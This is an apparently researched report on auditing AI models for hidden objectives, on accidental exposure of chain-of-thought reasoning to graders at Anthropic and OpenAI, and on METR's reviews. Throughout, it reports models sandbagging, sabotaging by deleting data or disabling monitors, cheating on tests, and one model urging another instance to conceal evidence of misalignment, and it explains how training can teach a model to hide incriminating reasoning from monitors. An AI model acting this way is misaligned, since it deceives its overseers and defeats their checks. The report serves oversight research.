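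It is less clear whether weights alone were enough in the original game, because the sparse autoencoder used there had been trained on the planted documents. The interpretability result therefore depended partly on process access. The replication used a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents, and it still contained a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, such as by adding a country's population in brackets. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and used their own training prompts to find the feature. It also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they were unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know the hidden objective.

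The behavioural tricks were also fragile. Both worked on the replicated model before the third stage of training, but afterwards the rate of leaks fell to nearly zero. An outsider with a suitable interface might therefore have succeeded with the original model but failed with a close copy.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access more systematically. They used small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models,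 most of the benefit of internal access came from the first layer of activations, and further layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. These auditors learned from labelled examples of the fault, which the four teams did not have, so the results apply to recognising a known problem rather than discovering an unknown one.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

A result from one model may depend on how its makers planted the flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. In each pair, one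 was trained more strongly than the other not to admit the behaviour.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and, in most tests, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target model and tool.

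| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A helper model writes many openings, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The helper supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
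| Petri transcripts | The agent reads the results of a standard automated test | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals, and they outperformed all five that do. AuditBench gave no auditor the training data, which may explain the apparent conflict with the four teams' result. The best tool's lead also came from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of audits. A model that continues plain text may well produce something like its training documents, so the agent probably recovered some of the training data from the model's replies.

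The method of planting the flaw made as much difference as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and trained less strongly against confessing, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations and trained more strongly against confessing. On the latter, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3 or 4 points on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

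A tool can also provide good evidence that the agent fails to use. One group of models wrote programs that just returned the answers a test expected. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint of this by showing features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool helped in other cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 8, and adding an activation oracle instead, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14.

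Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors looked for a hidden goal and failed to find one, this would provide "some assurance". AuditBench's figures can show roughly how much. Say there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, that an audit finds such a goal with probability *d*, and that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is

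0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9).

If *d* is 87%, the rate for the best tool on the easiest models, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.5%. If *d* is 22%, it falls only to 8%. An evaluator testing a new model does not know which rate applies. Better black-box methods cannot remove the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box test can find certain planted flaws.

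### Audits that include harmless models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not penalise an agent that always suspects something. In practice false alarms matter, and they can come from a faulty reward in the auditor's training. Rosu and Wang (2026) found in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that auditors rewarded for alarming results learned to manufacture them. Rewards that compared two audits of the same target worked better, but false alarms stayed low only when the training included harmless models.

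Human auditors raised many false alarms in a game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors had the weights of five models but no information about their training. Two were sandbagging, or doing worse on tests than they could. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They had cleared one of the sandbagging models and suspected all three harmless ones, partly because the opposing team had given some models odd behaviors unrelated to sandbagging.

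The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They improved to two out of five, still no better than guessing, which would get two or three right on average. Training on a single correct answer reliably brought out the abilities the sandbaggers had concealed, though it sometimes improved harmless models too. The auditors ran out of time to try this on every task, but Taylor and colleagues think doing so would probably have exposed the second sandbagger.

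A third blind audit went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling safety monitors, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

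The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many showing milder misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He knew that he was looking for sabotage, and no one had trained these models to hide it. He succeeded where the auditors of the sandbagging models failed, although they had the weights and he worked mainly from transcripts. The difference therefore cannot be due to deeper access and is more likely due to the lack of concealment.

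### Do planted flaws resemble accidental ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones because researchers usually add them through brief, narrow training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways to find AuditBench's planted behaviours by comparing a model with a reference model, such as its version before fine-tuning. One examines the difference between the two models' weights, where most of the planted change lies along a single direction. A flaw that develops gradually over months of training may not be concentrated in this way, and outsiders rarely have an earlier version without the flaw for comparison.

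The training data in Marks's experiment was also unusually informative because it included documents that spelled out the flaw. A good search could therefore find both the behaviour and its cause. OpenAI had no such document to explain the goblins, so its staff had to compare rewards, which a sample of the training text would not have included.

In other ways planted flaws are harder to find. Marks and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, and the makers of the sandbagging models were trying to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues say that these sandbagging models represent a malicious developer and may be harder to detect than models that start sandbagging by accident, whose chain of thought might, for example, reveal the sandbagging. GPT-4o's flattery was accidental, and users noticed it within two days because the model hadn't been trained to hide it.

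Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied flaws that nobody had planted. Their automated system, CHIVE, finds surprising behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, then edits the prompt to see what makes the behaviour stop. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function returned numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error occurred once in 30 attempts. The original names apparently led Gemma to assume a range without doing the arithmetic.

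The researchers then showed another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They tested whether this model predicted better with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had developed. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. The tools usually picked up the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

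This is a reason not to assume that success with planted flaws will carry over to natural ones. But the tools had less to add here, because the predicting model could already see the odd behaviour in the conversation, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what the problem is. CHIVE also explains behaviour only in terms of the prompt. Its experiments can show that parameter names mislead Gemma, but finding out why Gemma came to rely on them would require examining how Google trained it.

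## Rewards that saw the model's reasoning: training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see models' chains of thought during training. Users had noticed GPT-4o's flattery, but they were unlikely to notice this error because it was in the graders' inputs and may not have affected the models' answers.

### Why developers hide the reasoning from graders

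Developers search a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A model that is about to cheat on a programming task may write that it will just make the tests pass. A monitor, usually another language model, can flag the remark even if the finished code looks fine.

Now suppose the grader also reads the remark and takes off 8 points whenever the reasoning admits to cheating. If cheating otherwise earns 10 points because the tests pass, and honest work earns 6 on average, then open cheating earns 2 and silent cheating still earns 10, so training favours silent cheating. The model behaves as badly as before, but the monitor no longer has its best evidence.

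A model can hide only some of its reasoning this way. Such training probably makes a model less inclined to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and does less to improve its silent thinking, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) Anthropic similarly argues that a model could not easily carry out a complicated plan without writing about it. But a decision to cheat takes little thought, so a model could easily leave it out of its written reasoning.

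### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's stated practice was not to base rewards on the model's reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5, saying that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. Readers could not check this claim about the development process.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an exception. A technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, an episode being one attempt at a task. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share of them came late in training.

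In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed another error, which had exposed the model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of its RL episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The February card had therefore described only one of two faults in Opus 4.6's training, and probably the smaller one.

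The problem continued in later models. A reader's comment on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* puts the share of affected episodes at 7.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. In late May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 put that model's share at roughly 0.1%. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed, but through a miscommunication inside the company that came out when the evaluation group METR asked about it.

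Anthropic's descriptions of the two technical errors are only a few sentences long and do not explain who found them or how. Anthropic also removed text from the passage on the larger error to protect intellectual property. The company had automated monitors that read transcripts during RL, and in a trial they reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. But those monitors checked for bad behaviour by the model, and the larger error was in the code that scored the model.

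Readers of Redwood's post disagreed about whether the exposure could have mattered. One argued that the reward for an office task depends on whether the model completed it, so the model's thoughts would not affect the score. Another replied that a reward model might well penalize a stated intention to cheat, whatever the task. Anthropic's account at least partly supports the second reader. In some cases, the code with access to the reasoning included preference models, which judge the quality of a response, so Anthropic accepts that they would have put some pressure on the reasoning. It does not know whether the effect on Mythos Preview was significant.

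### Reading what the grader received

Redwood Research estimated that finding the 8% error should have taken a few person-hours. Someone could have picked 100 episodes at random and read exactly what the reward code or reward model received in each. The chance that at least one of those 100 inputs would contain the model's reasoning is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%.

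| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (smaller error) | under 0.01% | under 1% | at least 30,000 |

A reviewer who knows how the company organises its training can do better than this. The 8% error occurred in only three areas, so a few samples from every type of task would probably have revealed it. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests concentrating on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If all of Opus 4.6's exposed episodes had fallen in the last tenth of training, they would have been ten times as common there, and a sample of 3,000 episodes from that part would have been about as likely to include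 one as a sample of 30,000 from the whole of training.

The reviewer also has to know that the reasoning should not be there. Redwood says the inspection would probably have worked if someone had made this clear to the inspector, and suspects miscommunication may have been part of the problem.

Redwood also proposes an automated check that can run at scale. The developer takes a random sample of finished episodes, changes the reasoning in each while leaving the actions and the answer alone, and scores both versions. If the reward code has no access to the reasoning, the score should stay the same. A language-model grader may score identical inputs differently, so the developer first has to score some episodes several times to measure the chance variation. Differences larger than that would reveal that the reasoning had leaked to the grader.

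This check tests whether the reasoning affects the score, while reading the grader's inputs shows whether the grader can see the reasoning. A grader might ignore most changes to the wording and react only to an admission of cheating. Some of the edits should therefore add or remove such admissions, or the check could pass a grader that would teach a model to hide them.

Redwood thinks a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most faulty tasks before training. It speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

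Outsiders could not have run any of these checks, even though they took little effort. They would have needed the graders' inputs to read samples of them, and the reward code to rescore edited episodes. Even full access to Mythos Preview's weights would not have given them the inputs or the code.

### Looking for the effect in the finished models

Outsiders might still hope to find signs of the fault in a model's behaviour, and one published result could have been such a sign. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to do an ordinary task and a harmful side task at once without making a monitor suspicious. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. A model that had learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning would show a drop like this.

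A model that had simply become more capable would produce the same result, and Anthropic interpreted the result as a real improvement in stealth. The test may also have been unreliable. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was likely to do worse than reported.

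Later models give some evidence that the exposed reasoning was not the main cause of the stealth. Opus 4.8 had far fewer exposed episodes than Opus 4.7, yet Anthropic found roughly the same rates of stealth in the two models. But Anthropic began training both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with transcripts from earlier models. If it did the same with Opus 4.8, that model could have inherited habits of concealment from models with more exposure.

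Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for hidden messages in its reasoning, such as information coded in the choice of punctuation. Its researchers fine-tuned two copies of the model from before post-training, one on 11,000 mathematics transcripts with the original reasoning and the other on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased, which should destroy any code. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the original wording probably contained no useful hidden information.

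That is good evidence against a code, but a paraphrase cannot restore thoughts the model never wrote down, and a penalty on admissions would encourage such omissions. METR also doubted that the result would carry over from mathematics to other subjects. It thought a model might gain more from hiding its reasoning when deciding whether to cheat on a problem or give up.

### OpenAI's scan of past training

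Redwood's critique of Anthropic praised OpenAI for "seemingly" keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Redwood believed this because models such as o3 were willing to describe their own bad intentions, and because OpenAI staff were reportedly working hard to protect the reasoning. In May 2026, a month later, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. Even well-informed outsiders who had read the models' reasoning had been too optimistic about how OpenAI trained the models.

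OpenAI found the fault itself by building a system that automatically detects when training exposes a chain of thought to a grader, and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). Before publishing its post, OpenAI showed Redwood a draft, discussed it with them in detail, and added answers to their most important questions.

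OpenAI argued that the fault had probably done little harm. It first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two blind graders given slightly different instructions, so seeing the reasoning had no obvious effect on the scores.

OpenAI then checked the models' monitorability scores, which measure how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning to detect particular kinds of behaviour. The scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has released data and code for many of these tests, so outsiders can run them on the finished models, but only OpenAI has the checkpoints needed to see what happened during training.

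OpenAI also described experiments in which it put pressure on the model's reasoning during RL and then looked for changes. The amounts of training it tried did not alter the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

### Effects too small for the tests to see

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have raised about the risk of deploying these models. The figure is a personal judgement about how worried to be, not the probability that the models were unharmed.

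OpenAI's tests could still miss weak or rare effects. For example, if two blind graders with different instructions disagree about 3% of attempts, and seeing the reasoning changes the score in another 1%, the comparison might not detect the change. Redwood suggested a more sensitive measure, the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training. OpenAI had not published that figure.

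Redwood gave a hypothetical example of what the tests could miss. In 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model's reasoning mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, and the grader gives lower scores only to those attempts. The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same.

The review gives the share of all attempts involved as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. Multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 attempts in a million. The printed figure would be correct if the effect occurred in 1% of the affected attempts. The comparison of graders could not rule out an effect of about that size.

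The correction matters because the example depends on how much training such a small share represents. OpenAI did not disclose the scale of its RL, which is commercially sensitive, and Redwood called this the most important fact missing from the post. As a guess, Redwood supposed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes):

- If the reasoning changed the score in 1% of affected attempts, the pressure fell on up to 1.5 billion tokens.
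- If it did so in 0.1% of them, as in the example, the pressure fell on about 150 million.

Redwood argued that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of OpenAI's training might be more RL than almost any published study of the problem has used. That argument still holds for the largest effect the evidence allows, but it is weaker for the example of the power-seeking model, which involves a tenth as much training as the review implies. Both figures also assume that the 1.5% applies to all of the RL, which OpenAI's post left unclear, and that the effect on the model grows in proportion to the pressure.

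OpenAI's experiments only partly fill this gap. They are good evidence about the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But a habit that appears in one attempt in a thousand might disappear faster or more slowly than the general tone changes, and Redwood asked OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare admissions of that kind.

Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of the model's goals in its reasoning at perhaps 3%. If it had, monitors would probably still work against harmful actions, because a damaging plan would still tend to appear in the model's reasoning while the model carried it out. But the developer would have lost evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on that model's outputs might also leave such signs out of their reasoning.

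Redwood also warned against giving these accidents too much weight. Training on a model's final answers can change how it reasons, even if no grader sees the reasoning, and so can fine-tuning on older models' outputs. Redwood thinks either may have affected OpenAI's models more than the accident did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but that Anthropic's technical errors are not the main reason. A company could therefore truthfully say that no grader had ever seen its models' reasoning, even if that reasoning is a poor guide to what the models will do.

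### What to assume about undisclosed evidence

Redwood's verdict depended heavily on how it treated what OpenAI had not disclosed. It described three approaches: a reader can assume the best and suppose that the missing facts would support the company's conclusion, ignore any claim for which the company gives no evidence, or assume the worst and ask whether the post would be convincing if the company had selected the evidence to reassure people.

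OpenAI's post looked very reasonable to Redwood under the first approach and somewhat weaker under the second, which is closest to the approach behind the 80% judgement. Under the third, it was "absolutely not convincing".

OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario of a power-seeking model was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Those reasons may well be good, since people or automated monitors may have read enough of the training transcripts to notice if one in a thousand mentioned a sinister goal. A reader who assumes the best would dismiss the scenario, and one who ignores undefended claims would leave it open. A reader who assumes the worst would suspect that the reasons are poor, or that OpenAI has seen something it would rather not publish.

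An omission is evidence of bad news only if the company would be more likely to omit bad news than good. OpenAI would probably keep the scale of its RL secret whatever the number was, so that omission is weak evidence about whether the models are safe. The average difference between the graders' rewards would reveal much less about the company's methods, and a reassuring figure would have strengthened OpenAI's case. Its absence is therefore a better reason for doubt, although OpenAI may not have calculated it.

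If readers assumed the worst only about companies that publish, OpenAI would look worse than a developer that had the same fault and never searched for it. To be consistent, readers would have to assume that graders see the reasoning at every company that has not shown otherwise. That would be harsh but not absurd, given that two leading developers made the same mistake.

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by showing sensitive facts to a reviewer in confidence. Anthropic did so with its risk report on Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted text and answers to more than two dozen questions. It learned, for example, that a scan of the training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Yet METR's review, completed in early March 2026, does not mention that reward code had received the model's reasoning. Anthropic disclosed the larger error the following month.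 Confidential access let METR examine Anthropic's claims, but METR could still miss a fault that the company had not yet found or had not mentioned.

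## METR's tests and document reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic models

METR, which reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. It tests models and reviews developers' safety arguments, and in 2026 it began to assess whole companies. It takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and tokens from developers, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has also tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement. Because METR did all this work, differences in what it could find out are probably due more to access than to skill, although the models and companies also differed.

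### The test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and let it read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire METR had written for an earlier project and a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding app. The materials listed do not include weights, training data or graders.

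METR measures a model's ability to do software work as a time horizon. It estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them, and then has the model attempt them all. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the model an even chance. If *h* is the horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is roughly

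1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

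| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 32 hours. It solves 6 honestly, fails 3 honestly and cheats on the other 11. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30% and the formula, with β at 0.8, gives a horizon of 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the rate to 85% and the horizon to about 280 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves 6 successes out of 9 and a horizon of about 76 hours. METR's real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, but it is also sensitive to how cheating is counted, because a strong model solves nearly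 all the short tasks and the estimate therefore depends on a small number of long ones.

Each treatment assumes something different about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would have solved none of those tasks, and counting it as success assumes it would have solved them all. Discarding the attempts assumes it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat most when a task is hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. Cheating had been a minor problem for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, when counting it as success raised the estimate only to 3 hours 50 minutes.

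METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so METR's main conclusion depended partly on the developer's own results.

METR could detect the cheating from the model's behavior but could not trace it to a step in training. It noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. An outsider can test this by changing the wording, but would need the training tasks and their graders to find out whether training had rewarded similar tricks.

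### Why METR found open misbehaviour reassuring

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because a company that could detect these fairly open faults would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

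This argument depends on how OpenAI trained the model. If training had penalised reasoning that admits to misbehaviour, the visible faults would be the ones the model had not yet learned to hide. METR therefore lists OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought among those it finds encouraging. But this is a claim about the development process, and a company can break such a policy by accident. OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. METR had OpenAI's answers to its questionnaire, but not the material needed to check them.

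Even if OpenAI kept to the policy, the argument is stronger for some faults than for others. A model that writes openly about cheating has evidently not learned to hide all such thoughts, but this is weaker evidence that it doesn't hide rare thoughts of gaining power, like those in Redwood's hypothetical example. The incidents OpenAI caught also don't show how many it missed. If it caught 20, there might have been 21 in total, or 200. To estimate the proportion caught, someone could stage incidents inside the company and count how many its monitors detect.

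METR accepts much of this. It says developers need to ensure that models aren't just getting better at evading the monitors. It also says a traditional test before release cannot establish this, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood OpenAI's review to be about confidential information. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public facts. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

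### The question that corrected Anthropic's answer

An outside evaluator can also look for weaknesses in a safety argument written by the developer, an approach Anthropic tried in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR examined that argument over about two months, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a critique by an internal team, and sample data from its alignment tests.

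METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR needed to make and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One was that the model had received no negative rewards for reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible and that people inside the company had miscommunicated about its training methods. Anthropic then revised parts of its risk report.

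The correction affected Anthropic's central argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that a model with deceptive motives would have had to work out how to hide them without writing anything down. METR objected that hiding a motive might take no planning, because RL could have taught the model not to mention it. The correction made this more plausible, since training might have put pressure on the reasoning. METR classed this as a significant issue but still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

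METR identified an assumption on which the argument depended, and asked about it again when it noticed that the first answer needed more support. Anthropic found the fault, which METR could not have done alone because it did not have the reward code. If METR had accepted the first answer, the review would have included a false statement about training as an assurance, though apparently nobody had meant to mislead. Bowman and colleagues say that the exercise supported changes to training intended to make the model's reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

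Preparing material for an outsider can have the same effect. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

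### What METR had to take on trust

For the pilot review, METR relied on Anthropic's word for several facts about the model and its development:

- Anthropic estimated how much more effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. This helped it argue that the new model was not dramatically more capable. METR learned something about the method but could not directly verify the figures.
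- The checklist covered whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training, and whether it did unusual amounts of hidden computation between the words it wrote. METR could not publish the answers, so readers do not know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.
- Anthropic said it had received no whistleblower reports of relevant violations of its safety policy.
- The checklist also asked whether Anthropic had withheld anything a researcher would consider essential. A reviewer can hardly check this without already knowing what is missing.

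METR tried to verify Anthropic's checklist answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time of the review, METR had completed one interview and found no substantial inconsistency. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, a single interview would have a 10% chance of reaching such a person. METR would need 29 interviews for a 95% chance, even if the volunteers were a random sample and spoke freely.

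OpenAI gave similar assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including that no direct training pressure had taught it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it was assuming they were true without having verified them.

### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

Private answers also affected METR's March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 risk report. The problems with SHADE-Arena made METR slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments. The scan for power-seeking incentives had missed some training tasks, but METR worried much less about these after learning that people had done a basic check of them.

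METR found another weakness just by comparing documents. Anthropic's report said that none of 16 employees surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. The public system card showed that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. Without a fuller description of the follow-up, METR could not tell whether it had cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on the employees. Either way, METR did not think that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

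METR's own tests had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though the test methods were not identical. Together with other researchers' results, this convinced METR that Opus 4.6 had some mild faults that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and might have worse ones. Three months later, METR treated known misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol as a good sign. The two judgements are consistent, because OpenAI had caught and reported incidents itself, whereas Anthropic's assessment had missed some of what outsiders found.

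METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026). This evidence does not exist when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic revised its risk report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original. Publishing both is useful because a developer can answer an objection with new evidence or simply delete the sentence that prompted it, and readers could not tell which from the final version alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it. However, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about changes in training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

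The amount of access still varies between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. METR had extensive non-public data when it reviewed another section of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

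### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

METR's review of gpt-oss was much narrower. OpenAI had simulated an attack on the model to test whether it reached the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, as defined in the company's safety policy. It asked reviewers to suggest only improvements to its experiments that it could make within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini.

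METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have affected how OpenAI classified a model. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

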